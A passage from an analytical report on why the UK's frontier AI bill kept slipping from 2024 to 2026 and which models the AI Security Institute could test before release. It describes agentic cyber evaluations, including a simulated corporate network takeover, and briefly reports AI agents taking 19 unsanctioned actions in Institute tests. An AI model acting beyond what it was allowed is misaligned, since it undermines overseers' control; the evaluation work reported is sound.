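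Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat peer, raised the opposing concern with Kyle at the November hearing. He cited Nobel prize-winning AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings that humans could lose control of the technology, and asked whether the Institute or an international body would have "teeth to step in" if it found a model unsafe. Kyle replied that he took the dangers seriously and spoke about the Institute's new status, the work of existing regulators and the need for international standards, but he did not name any power to intervene.

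A month later, Kyle himself made a good argument for such a power. He complained to MPs that technology companies could release a product without first proving that it was safe, while everything on the committee's table, including the bottles and pens, had to meet that standard. He was talking about social media algorithms, but it is difficult to see why the principle should apply to a pen and not to a model that might help someone make a weapon. A developer could fairly reply that regulators know how to test a pen, but that the science of testing AI was still young. This would justify a narrow power to delay a release when there is strong evidence of serious harm, rather than a requirement to prove every model safe.

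Relying on existing regulators also left a gap. Kyle told MPs that regulators would take over once a model was on the market, while AISI concentrated on testing before release. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, worried about the handover because even within health care, one regulator oversees the development of a product and another oversees the service that uses it. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, because if it can help with cyber attacks on banks, hospitals and power stations, no single sector's regulator is clearly responsible for its developer. The regulators were also short of money for this work. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the government had given them £10 million to build up their abilities in AI, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade.

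Any enforcer would have had to deal with frontier developers based mostly abroad. The paper argued that fines have limited effect on companies' behaviour, and that keeping a model out of Britain does little for safety if it is on sale everywhere else. This is a strong objection to relying on a British ban to contain a dangerous model, but a weaker one to penalties for refusing a test. Britain would not need the power to stop a model's worldwide release to make a company hand it over. Refusing would only have to be worse for the company than a few weeks of testing by the Institute, and losing British customers or government contracts might have been enough.

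## Why the bill kept slipping, February 2025 to July 2026

In January 2025 ministers promised to publish their proposals shortly. A month later they no longer indicated when. Lord Patel asked in the Lords on 10 February which areas of AI existing regulators did not cover. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, replied that frontier models were "the unregulated area" and that the government wanted to bring in "some form of legislation in due course" (Hansard, 2025).

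Later that month the Guardian reported that the bill would not appear before the summer. Its sources were anonymous Labour figures, who disagreed about how far the work had got. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* quotes one senior figure saying there were still "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another suggested that a bill had existed since before Christmas, but that ministers were reluctant to introduce it because it could make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both may be right if officials had a draft that ministers had not approved. That would fit the January plan to consult on a question as basic as which models the law should cover.

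The technology department said it was "continuing to refine" its proposals and would hold a public consultation in due course (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*).

### The Institute's new name

On 14 February 2025, the department announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said the Institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, which other parts of his department would deal with.

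Kyle's "always" is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which included bias and discrimination. The Institute's work probably changed less in practice than on paper, since the test results it published in May 2024 mostly concerned dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards. Kyle also kept loss of control on the list, citing the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

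Kyle also said the Institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. It would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The Institute could download open models, whose weights developers have published, but it still needed the developer's consent to test a closed one. Kyle did not propose how it could test one if the developer refused.

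Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry, welcomed the prospect of scrutiny of AI in defence. But she warned that superficial testing in the name of security could clear systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle, in his statement, described the work as based on partnerships with the companies.

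Kyle told MPs that he wanted to protect the Institute from ministers, including himself. Ten weeks later, he had changed its name and narrowed its stated remit, neither of which required a vote in Parliament.

### A wider bill, then no bill

In June 2025 the press reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next session of Parliament. Ministers may have been moving towards such a bill for some weeks. On 29 April Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, asked Vallance about preparations for the "cross-sectoral legislation" that the minister had mentioned (Hansard, 2025).

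A peer then asked for the date of a consultation on the most advanced models. Vallance replied on 2 July that the government was "looking at the case for legislation" to deliver its manifesto commitment. This was a retreat, because Labour had promised voters binding rules and was now only considering whether to make them. Only six days later, however, Feryal Clark promised an MP that legislation would come.

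On 21 July Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill, asked when ministers would publish the consultation and introduce the bill (Hansard, 2025). Vallance did not rule out a bill. He said a consultation would come, but that it would be "very wrong to try to rush" what he called "a more widespread AI Bill".

Ministers repeated their commitment at London Tech Week in June but had still not published a consultation when Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September, as City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* pointed out. In the Lords on 17 November, Holmes accused Labour of adopting the Conservatives' policy of "wait and see". Baroness Lloyd answered that existing rules already applied to AI, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

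Kendall was more direct with MPs on 3 December. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* that she did not expect an overarching AI bill in the session due to start in mid-2026, but did expect more specific legislation on emerging problems. A short law on frontier models could have counted as specific legislation, and Holmes later wrote in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that the government had listed frontier AI among the subjects that needed a new Act. But Hersey reported that the priority was protecting children online.

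By January 2026 the government was describing the problem differently. The minister was asked in the Lords about superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than people, and said that existing regulators would deal with AI, informed by the Institute's findings (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). Less than a year earlier, Vallance had said that frontier models were the area those regulators did not cover, and Parliament had not since given any of them new powers over frontier developers.

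| Date | Promise or position | Basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2024 | Ministers will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" | King's Speech | No bill in that session |
| 5–6 November 2024 | Kyle will make testing before release compulsory, reportedly within a year | On the record; timing from the press | No bill within a year |
| 10 January 2025 | Ministers will shortly publish proposals for consultation | On the record | No consultation |
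| February 2025 | The bill will wait until at least the summer | Anonymous Labour sources | No bill that summer |
| June 2025 | A "comprehensive" bill will cover safety and copyright in the next session | Press reports | Kendall did not expect one by December |
| 21 July 2025 | Ministers will consult on a wider bill but will not rush | Vallance, on the record | No consultation |
| 3 December 2025 | Specific laws are likelier than an overarching bill | Kendall, on the record | The next King's Speech had no AI bill |
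| 13 May 2026 | Ministers will relax some rules for trials of new technology, including AI | King's Speech briefing notes | Burnham replaced Starmer ten weeks later |

### The King's Speech of May 2026

The King's Speech in 2024 had included a sentence about the most powerful AI models, but the King did not mention AI when he opened the new session on 13 May 2026. *The King's Speech 2026*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, lists 37 bills and draft bills, none of them an AI bill. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the absence conspicuous in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

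AI does appear in the briefing notes for the Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would strengthen the duty of regulators such as the Environment Agency to consider economic growth, and would let ministers issue "strategic steers" on what growth meant for each regulator. It would also create "sandbox" powers. For example, if an existing rule stopped a company from trying an AI medical device in a hospital, the rule could be relaxed or suspended for a supervised trial. If the trial succeeded, ministers could quickly make the change permanent. The government promised safeguards for consumers, workers and human rights, and insisted that the bill was "not about deregulation".

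The sandbox would relax existing duties for businesses that want to use AI, a much larger group than the few developers who would have faced new duties under the 2024 plan. A hospital trial might show that a device misreads scans, but it would not show whether its underlying model could help to write malicious software. The notes also cite a finding that nearly a third of AI start-up leaders in Britain were considering moving abroad because of complex regulation and a shortage of capital. That may be a good argument for simpler rules, but Labour had never planned to apply its frontier bill to start-ups.

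Industry groups liked the sandboxes but said businesses still lacked clarity, while other critics worried about safeguards and weaker parliamentary scrutiny, according to Figueiredo's *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (2026). In a Lords debate on 4 June, Holmes demanded an end to the "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" (Hansard, 2026). But he wanted a law for every sector of the economy, so some of the loudest pressure on ministers was for a bill much harder to deliver than the one they had promised, which would have bound a handful of developers.

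### Washington

The best-known explanation, from the anonymous Labour sources of February 2025, is that ministers delayed the bill to please Donald Trump. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, made a weaker claim on the record. She said her committee had asked Vallance whether the absence of a bill was a response to criticism of European regulation by J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, and Elon Musk.

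Trump's election cannot explain the first delay, because the King's Speech of July 2024 contained no AI bill and came almost four months before he won. His victory also didn't immediately change what ministers said. Kyle told peers about compulsory testing on 5 November 2024, the day of the American election, and gave MPs his fullest account of the bill a month later. The promise to consult shortly came in January 2025, ten days before Trump took office.

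From February, the dates fit the theory of American influence much better. Three weeks after the inauguration, Vallance would say only "in due course". Vance attacked "excessive regulation" at the Paris AI summit the next day, so his speech cannot have prompted that answer, but ministers already knew the new administration's general view. Britain then joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. Twycross (2025) gave the official reason in a letter to a peer, saying that Britain agreed with much of the text but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance. That may be the true reason, but it doesn't rule out a wish to stay close to Washington.

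Trade talks gave ministers a reason to avoid quarrels for longer than that. Other negotiations followed the trade deal that the two countries announced in May 2025. If ministers had been waiting only for that deal to be signed, they could have brought the bill forward that summer. When Kendall told MPs in December that she did not expect an overarching bill, the government had just agreed a deal that spared British medicines American tariffs for three years, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025) records.

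The government was, however, willing to confront American technology companies on other subjects. By July 2026 Kendall was planning to ban social media companies from serving children under 16, and she told MPs that the companies had had their chance to make their products safe and had failed. The US administration disliked a duty to test AI models and is unlikely to have welcomed this plan either. Fear of Washington therefore seems to have been a reason ministers thought the AI bill was not worth a fight, but it does not seem to have ruled out every law that American companies disliked.

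### Copyright and the size of the bill

A dispute over copyright in another bill added to the problem. The Data (Use and Access) Bill dealt with subjects such as the sharing of public data, but in the first half of 2025 peers repeatedly tried to add protection for writers and musicians whose work AI companies use to train models. Ministers resisted, and the bill became law in June only after they promised further work on copyright. Kendall presented a progress report to Parliament that December, as the Act required (Hansard, 2025).

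That fight overlapped with the move to a comprehensive bill. Ministers had also seen that peers would use a suitable technology bill to raise copyright, so they may have expected the same with a short bill on frontier models. But copyright cannot explain the July 2024 delay, because the fight had not yet begun, and the bill Kyle described that autumn did not cover it. Copyright became a reason for delay because ministers decided to deal with it and frontier AI together.

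Once the government had tied the bill to copyright, a measure to make a few companies hand over models had to wait for a settlement between publishers, musicians and the whole AI industry, and none was reached. In March 2026 the government stepped back from its copyright plans. Kendall later told MPs about a "pause", with work continuing on AI labelling, on digital copies of people's faces and voices, and on payment for smaller creators. With copyright legislation no longer close to ready, this was an obvious moment to return to the short bill, but the King's Speech in May included neither that bill nor one on copyright.

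In July 2025 the government explained the delay with Vallance's warning against rushing. That is a reasonable explanation for a law touching every sector, but a much weaker one for the original plan, because ministers had already had a year to draft a duty for a handful of companies.

### Growth, new ministers and the voluntary system

The government's focus on economic growth fits more of the timeline than any other explanation. Starmer's government put growth at the centre of the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, and a month later one of the anonymous sources said ministers feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In March the department said the proposals would "incentivise innovation and investment". Kendall told MPs in December that growth was her first priority. By May 2026 the government's main bill touching AI had "growth" in its title.

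The government was also seeking help and investment from the companies it had promised to regulate, while still deciding what to require of them by law. It announced a partnership with Anthropic on 14 February 2025, the day it renamed the Institute, and another with OpenAI on 21 July, the day Vallance warned peers against rushing. These dates do not show that either company asked for a delay.

Still, an AI law need not prevent growth. Kyle had promised that the bill would not toughen existing arrangements, and a month of testing costs little compared with training a frontier model. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which estimated that a five-year delay in rolling out AI would cost Britain more than £150 billion. That estimate is for slow adoption by businesses, which a short test before release would not cause. Ministers may have worried more about how a British AI law would look to investors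 than about what it would require.

The change of technology secretary had a limited effect on the delay. Kyle had missed his own timetable before he left, and Kendall told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that her priorities were "completely in alignment" with his. She was more interested in children's safety, though. In December she said that officials had found AI chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover, and that she would legislate if necessary. When the committee asked her in July 2026 about her greatest achievements, she named support for British AI companies, the social media ban and work to bring more women into technology (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)).

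Kendall said that parents had been "crying out for help" over social media. No comparable group of voters was demanding a law on frontier models, although the idea was popular. City AM cited YouGov polling in which 96 per cent of people wanted audits of powerful AI systems.

Ministers also came to use the voluntary system as an answer to calls for a law. When an MP asked in October 2025 about compulsory testing before release, Narayan, who had replaced Clark, pointed to the Institute's voluntary work. That work had covered more than 30 models since 2023, including some already on the market. Belief that the system worked cannot have caused the delay by itself, because Kyle had believed the same when he proposed the bill. But as long as the Institute kept getting models to test, ministers could postpone the bill without having to explain a visible failure.

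Kendall raised a different objection in July 2026, when she told MPs that Parliament made technology law far too slowly. The Online Safety Act had taken eight years and was still not fully in force, she said, and companies would find a way round specific rules. Michelle Donelan had made much the same case for waiting in 2023. This objection is a serious problem for a law that lists harmful features one by one, but a duty to submit a model for testing could stay the same while the tests changed.

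After Kendall's evidence in December 2025, the department said in a written answer that it wanted most AI regulated at the point of use, for example when a bank or hospital uses it, with the Institute studying the security risks of frontier models. It would not "speculate on legislation" in future sessions, but said it would act if evidence showed the need. The government did not mention Trump in any of its public explanations for the delay.

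Most likely, different causes delayed the bill at different times. In 2024 ministers had not settled what it should contain, and in early 2025 they became more worried about Washington and investors. They then expanded the bill until it depended on a copyright settlement they could not reach, and under Kendall they focused on children online. The evidence for the worries of early 2025 is the weakest, since it rests on anonymous briefings and the timing of events.

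As the bill kept slipping, developers had less and less reason to expect a law. Hersey wrote in *The UK has everything it needs to regulate AI* (January 2026) that it was no longer clear when the government might publish an AI bill, "if at all".

### Burnham breaks up the department

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, after Starmer resigned, and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on his first day. Kendall lost her post. Vallance also left his ministerial job, Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* reported, but four days later Burnham made him chair of a new AI Taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reported that Narayan, a junior minister since September 2025, had become Minister for Artificial Intelligence and would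 attend cabinet.

The government divided the old department's work among three others. Science went to a renamed business department and online safety to the culture department. Responsibility for AI strategy and the Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Specifically, the Institute came under the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that also housed the taskforce and the prime minister's staff.

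Ministers said the old arrangement had treated technology as a separate sector when it was the foundation of all future industry and public services. A Labour source told the Financial Times of "a sense that DSIT has not been firing on all cylinders" (Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*). People familiar with the discussions said the plan had started inside the Cabinet Office, which gained from the change (City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time': Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*). Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called it short-termism to break up a department just after the hard work of establishing it.

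The reorganisation could help or hinder the frontier bill. The Institute was now much closer to the one minister who could insist on parliamentary time for a bill, and a short law on testing would fall mostly within a single office's responsibilities. But a comprehensive bill like the one Kyle had wanted in 2025 would need several departments to agree, and the department that had worked on it no longer existed. Burnham's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), gave the taskforce the job of transforming public services and unlocking growth, but included no plan to legislate.

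## Which models the Institute was given, 2024 to August 2026

Ministers could defend the voluntary system as long as developers kept giving the Institute models to test. The government does not routinely disclose which models those were. The evidence is scattered across the Institute's own reports, the system cards in which developers describe how they tested a model, and companies' answers to journalists.

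Pre-release access improved soon after the dispute over Claude 3 in spring 2024. Anthropic let the Institute test a near-final version of its next model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before releasing it that June. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that the testers had only the shallowest kind of access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a guess, but if it is right, the test was a weak measure of what the model could do.

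The Institute then tested two models jointly with its American counterpart. The two institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms this. They then tested o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, before its release on 5 December, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI's system card confirms the test but omits the results.

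For 2025 the timing of access is harder to establish. TIME found that Google gave the Institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) noted that Meta had published little about the safety of Llama 4, and that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which the company called "not a frontier model". *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the Institute that year to strengthen their safeguards and gave its testers deep access to their systems.

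The Institute has published scores for many more models than these. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) compares Mythos Preview with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and others. But a score does not show that the Institute had a model before release, because it can test any model as a customer once the model is on sale.

By May 2026 the Institute had also compared a newer version of Mythos with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). In late July the Institute ran 122 tests on agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

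In the table below, "not established" means the named source does not show whether the Institute had the model before release. The developer's system card may show this, and the phrase is not evidence that the developer refused access.

| Developer and model | Release | Access before release? | Kind and length of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3 | March 2024 | No, reportedly | None | Politico |
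| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes | Near-final model; length unknown | *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | Yes | Pre-release version for a "limited period" | US AISI and UK AISI |
| OpenAI, o1 | 5 December 2024 | Yes | A version of the model; length unknown | NIST; OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | No | Access at an unknown date after release | TIME |
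| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | Not established | Unknown | Nolan |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Not established | Unknown | Nolan |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Not established | Cyber tests, date unknown | AISI |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | Not established | Unknown | TIME |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not established | Cyber tests, date unknown | AISI |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Not established | Cyber tests, date unknown | AISI |
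| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not established | Unknown | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Not established | Cyber tests, date unknown | AISI |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April 2026 | Not established | Cyber tests; length unknown | AISI |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | By May 2026 | Not established | Cyber tests; length unknown | Shah |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | By July 2026 | Not established | Agent tests, 25–28 July | eWeek |
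| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | Not established | Agent tests, 25–28 July | eWeek |

### An early test: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The joint test of October 2024 covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The US and UK institutes ran separate tests and compared their methods and findings. It was the first time they had shared results of this kind, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The UK institute chose not to publish its biology findings.

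Its cyber test had 47 challenges. In each, the model had to break into a computer system and find a hidden string of text. Fifteen came from a public competition, for which human competitors' results were available. Experts wrote the other 32 privately, partly to make them less likely to appear in the model's training data. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required, from that of a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with no security training, to that of a veteran security expert.

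The model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task and a list of tools, and the model wrote out its reasoning and proposed a command. The software ran the command inside an isolated system and sent back the result, and the cycle repeated until the model found the string or ran out of time. Staff first tried this on separate practice challenges and fixed the faults they found, then ran the full set. They still had to correct a tool that kept timing out and an error in how they gave the model the name of its target. The model scored higher after these repairs, so a shorter test might have understated its ability.

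The Institute counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This measure is generous, since a model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the challenge about 89 per cent of the time. But it suits the threat, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't.

The upgraded model solved 90 per cent of the 29 easiest challenges, compared with 82 per cent for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the 14 challenges at the next level, which required one to three years of professional experience, it solved five (36 per cent), the earlier Sonnet solved four (29 per cent) and GPT-4o solved none. The one-challenge difference between the Claude models is very weak evidence that the upgrade made the model better at harder attacks, because the standard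 error on the 36 per cent figure is about 13 percentage points.

Testers also intervened to see how much human help the model needed. In one challenge, it found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with hints. In another, testers gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code, but it still failed to write a working attack. These results were probably more useful to Anthropic than the overall score, because they suggested that a novice using the model would still have lacked an important skill.

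US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release. It is unknown whether Anthropic changed the model as a result. The institutes warned that their findings did not indicate whether the model was safe to release, and that users with more time would probably find better ways to draw out its abilities and get round its safeguards.

### A 2026 test: Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026 the Institute needed much harder tests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Even these challenges test skills separately, though a real intruder has to combine many of them.

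The Institute had built a simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from initial scouting to full takeover of the network, and the Institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, still slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

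This success rate is not comparable with the percentages from 2024, because under the earlier measure a model that finishes 3 of 10 attempts counts as having solved the task. With only ten attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The finding that the model can complete such an attack is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how often it will.

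The result probably understates the model's ability, because performance was still improving at the Institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and an attacker who used more might do better. It probably also exaggerates the danger, because the simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

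Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office computers and never properly reached the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack that equipment. A month later, Shah reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, up from 3. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had passed it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

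AISI does not say when it received Mythos Preview or whether Anthropic changed anything because of the test. Anthropic had said the model was too powerful for general release, but AISI does not link that decision to its own findings in its account. The only advice AISI gives there is for potential victims to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "before deployment"

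By April 2024, Google DeepMind was the only major developer reported to have given the Institute access to its models. The best-documented case of late access, a year later, also involved Google DeepMind.

Google released an "experimental" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Within days it offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google had not yet published a model card, its usual account of safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch. She said an experimental release was a limited way to collect feedback and improve the model before then.

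On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported that the missing card broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. At the White House, Google had promised to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. PauseAI, the activist group that led the campaign against the release, says in its briefing *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the Institute had tested the model.

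The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and contained little about safety. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version. In it, Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. PauseAI called a protest for 30 June.

On 29 August the group published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary; Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner; and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" for releasing the model without the safety information it had promised at Seoul, and of refusing to confirm whether government bodies had tested it. Croft compared the release to a carmaker inviting the public to experiment and report back when the brakes failed.

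The letter asked Google to:

- define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model
- publish safety reports for future models on a set timetable
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say exactly when they did so

Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments. It said that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". When TIME asked further, Google said that it had shared the model with the Institute only after 25 March, though its first reply could easily have been read to mean that the Institute tested the model before release. Google also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

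Whether Google broke its commitment on testing depends partly on what counts as deployment. The public could first use Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, so the Institute was too late if deployment means first public access. Doshi's explanation implied that deployment means the launch of a finished product. Under that definition, the Institute may have tested the model "before deployment" even though hundreds of millions of people could already use it. A company that can choose its definition after a release can make almost any release comply.

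The parliamentarians' definition is better because a criminal can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. But it would not by itself have secured early access for the Institute. The Seoul commitments required companies to assess risks before deployment, but to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Google could therefore have accepted the stricter date, cited its own tests, and given the Institute the model after that date. In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google only to disclose information, not to provide early access.

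PauseAI's strongest charge was about that disclosure. At Seoul, companies promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing their models. Google took five months to say publicly that the Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did so only after a reporter pressed it. The commitments set no deadline, but the promise is of little use if a company can wait until months after a model's release to explain.

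Other companies were also open to criticism. By late August, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, told TIME that the group singled out Google because DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was nearby.

### What the 2025 agreements promised

In 2025 the government signed memoranda of understanding (statements of shared intent) with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These were mostly about economic growth and public services, with little on testing.

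Kyle and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), on 13 February. They agreed that Anthropic and the Institute would continue their joint research into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Partners Anthropic AI To Improve Public Services*.

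OpenAI's agreement followed in July. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) states that cooperation "may" include expanding the company's existing partnership with the Institute, through a new programme to share technical information and possible joint safety research. It does not commit OpenAI to handing over any model, before or after release.

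The agreement with Google DeepMind, which the government published on 11 December, goes furthest. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to give the Institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". It would also share information on signs that AI progress was speeding up and on AI's economic effects. The memorandum lasts 36 months.

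The memorandum came less than four months after the parliamentarians' letter and looks like an answer to the Gemini dispute, but it does not say whose requests the Institute's would take priority over or when access would begin. Google could give the Institute its next model a week after release and still claim to have given priority access, as long as every other outside tester got it later. The memorandum also does not define deployment or require Google to report who tested a model.

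AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement under which the two planned to study AI's economic impact and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. The Institute said this built on two years of collaboration, including model testing, so access had continued in some form since before the Gemini dispute.

The OpenAI and Google memoranda state that they are voluntary and not legally binding. ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI* pointed out that this is standard for a memorandum of understanding.

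Separate agreements, rather than these memoranda, probably govern day-to-day testing. Both memoranda leave room for binding agreements, and the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet refers to agreements with companies that allowed further tests after release. Those agreements might contain firmer terms on confidentiality or the length of tests. The public can read the statements of intent but not these working arrangements, which Clifford declined to describe in detail in 2023.

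### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Meta and xAI took part in the Bletchley testing session and signed the Seoul commitments, but much less is known about what they have given the Institute. The Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are "among" the companies that have worked with it on testing their most advanced models, which neither confirms nor rules out similar work with Meta and xAI. In January 2026, an MP asked about both companies by name, and Narayan declined to give details.

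Meta has published the weights of many of its models. The Institute can test such a model without permission once the weights are public, but by then anyone can download them. If the testers find that the model gives serious help with a biological weapon, Meta cannot recall the copies. Access before release therefore matters more for an open model than for one that a developer can still change or withdraw.

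The same applies to Chinese developers that publish their weights, but a Chinese developer that kept its weights private would have to consent to early testing. None of the three 2025 memoranda covers a Chinese company, and Zhipu.ai's signature on the Seoul commitments gave the Institute no right to its models.

In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing safeguards and evaluating high-risk capabilities.

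### Narayan's claim of "almost every" model

In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, by then the minister for AI, told Paul Sandle of Reuters that the Institute had access to almost every frontier model before deployment. He was referring to the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Only the United States had anything similar, and Narayan called the British position "really, really unique", as quoted in ITPro's *Reports*.

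The table neither confirms nor refutes this. The Institute had three of the 17 models before release and reportedly did not have two, but its access to the other 12 is not established. Its early access could therefore range from 18 per cent of the models, if developers withheld all 12, to 88 per cent, if they handed over all 12. The higher figure could reasonably count as "almost every", so the claim holds across the whole period only if the Institute had nearly all of the 12 before release. System cards for the later models may narrow the range considerably.

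Narayan may have meant only current practice, in which case Claude 3 and perhaps Gemini 2.5 Pro don't contradict his claim. He also had access to confidential information. But he was defending the voluntary system, and his claim can be interpreted in different ways. OpenAI had already said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and a minister could exclude other inconvenient releases on the same grounds. The dispute over Gemini shows that "before deployment" also leaves much room for interpretation.

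The claim also leaves out the quality of access, since a few days using the ordinary interface would count as much as a month testing a version without safeguards.

The public record is biased toward completed tests because refusals usually go undocumented. After a test, the Institute may publish a report, and the developer may mention the test in a system card, where government scrutiny reflects well on the company. When a developer withholds a model, neither side has much reason to announce it, since the company would look evasive and the Institute might damage a relationship it depends on. The two known cases of missing access became public because Jack Clark of Anthropic spoke to Politico and Google replied to TIME. The Institute could also have lacked access to models whose releases drew less press attention, without outsiders noticing.

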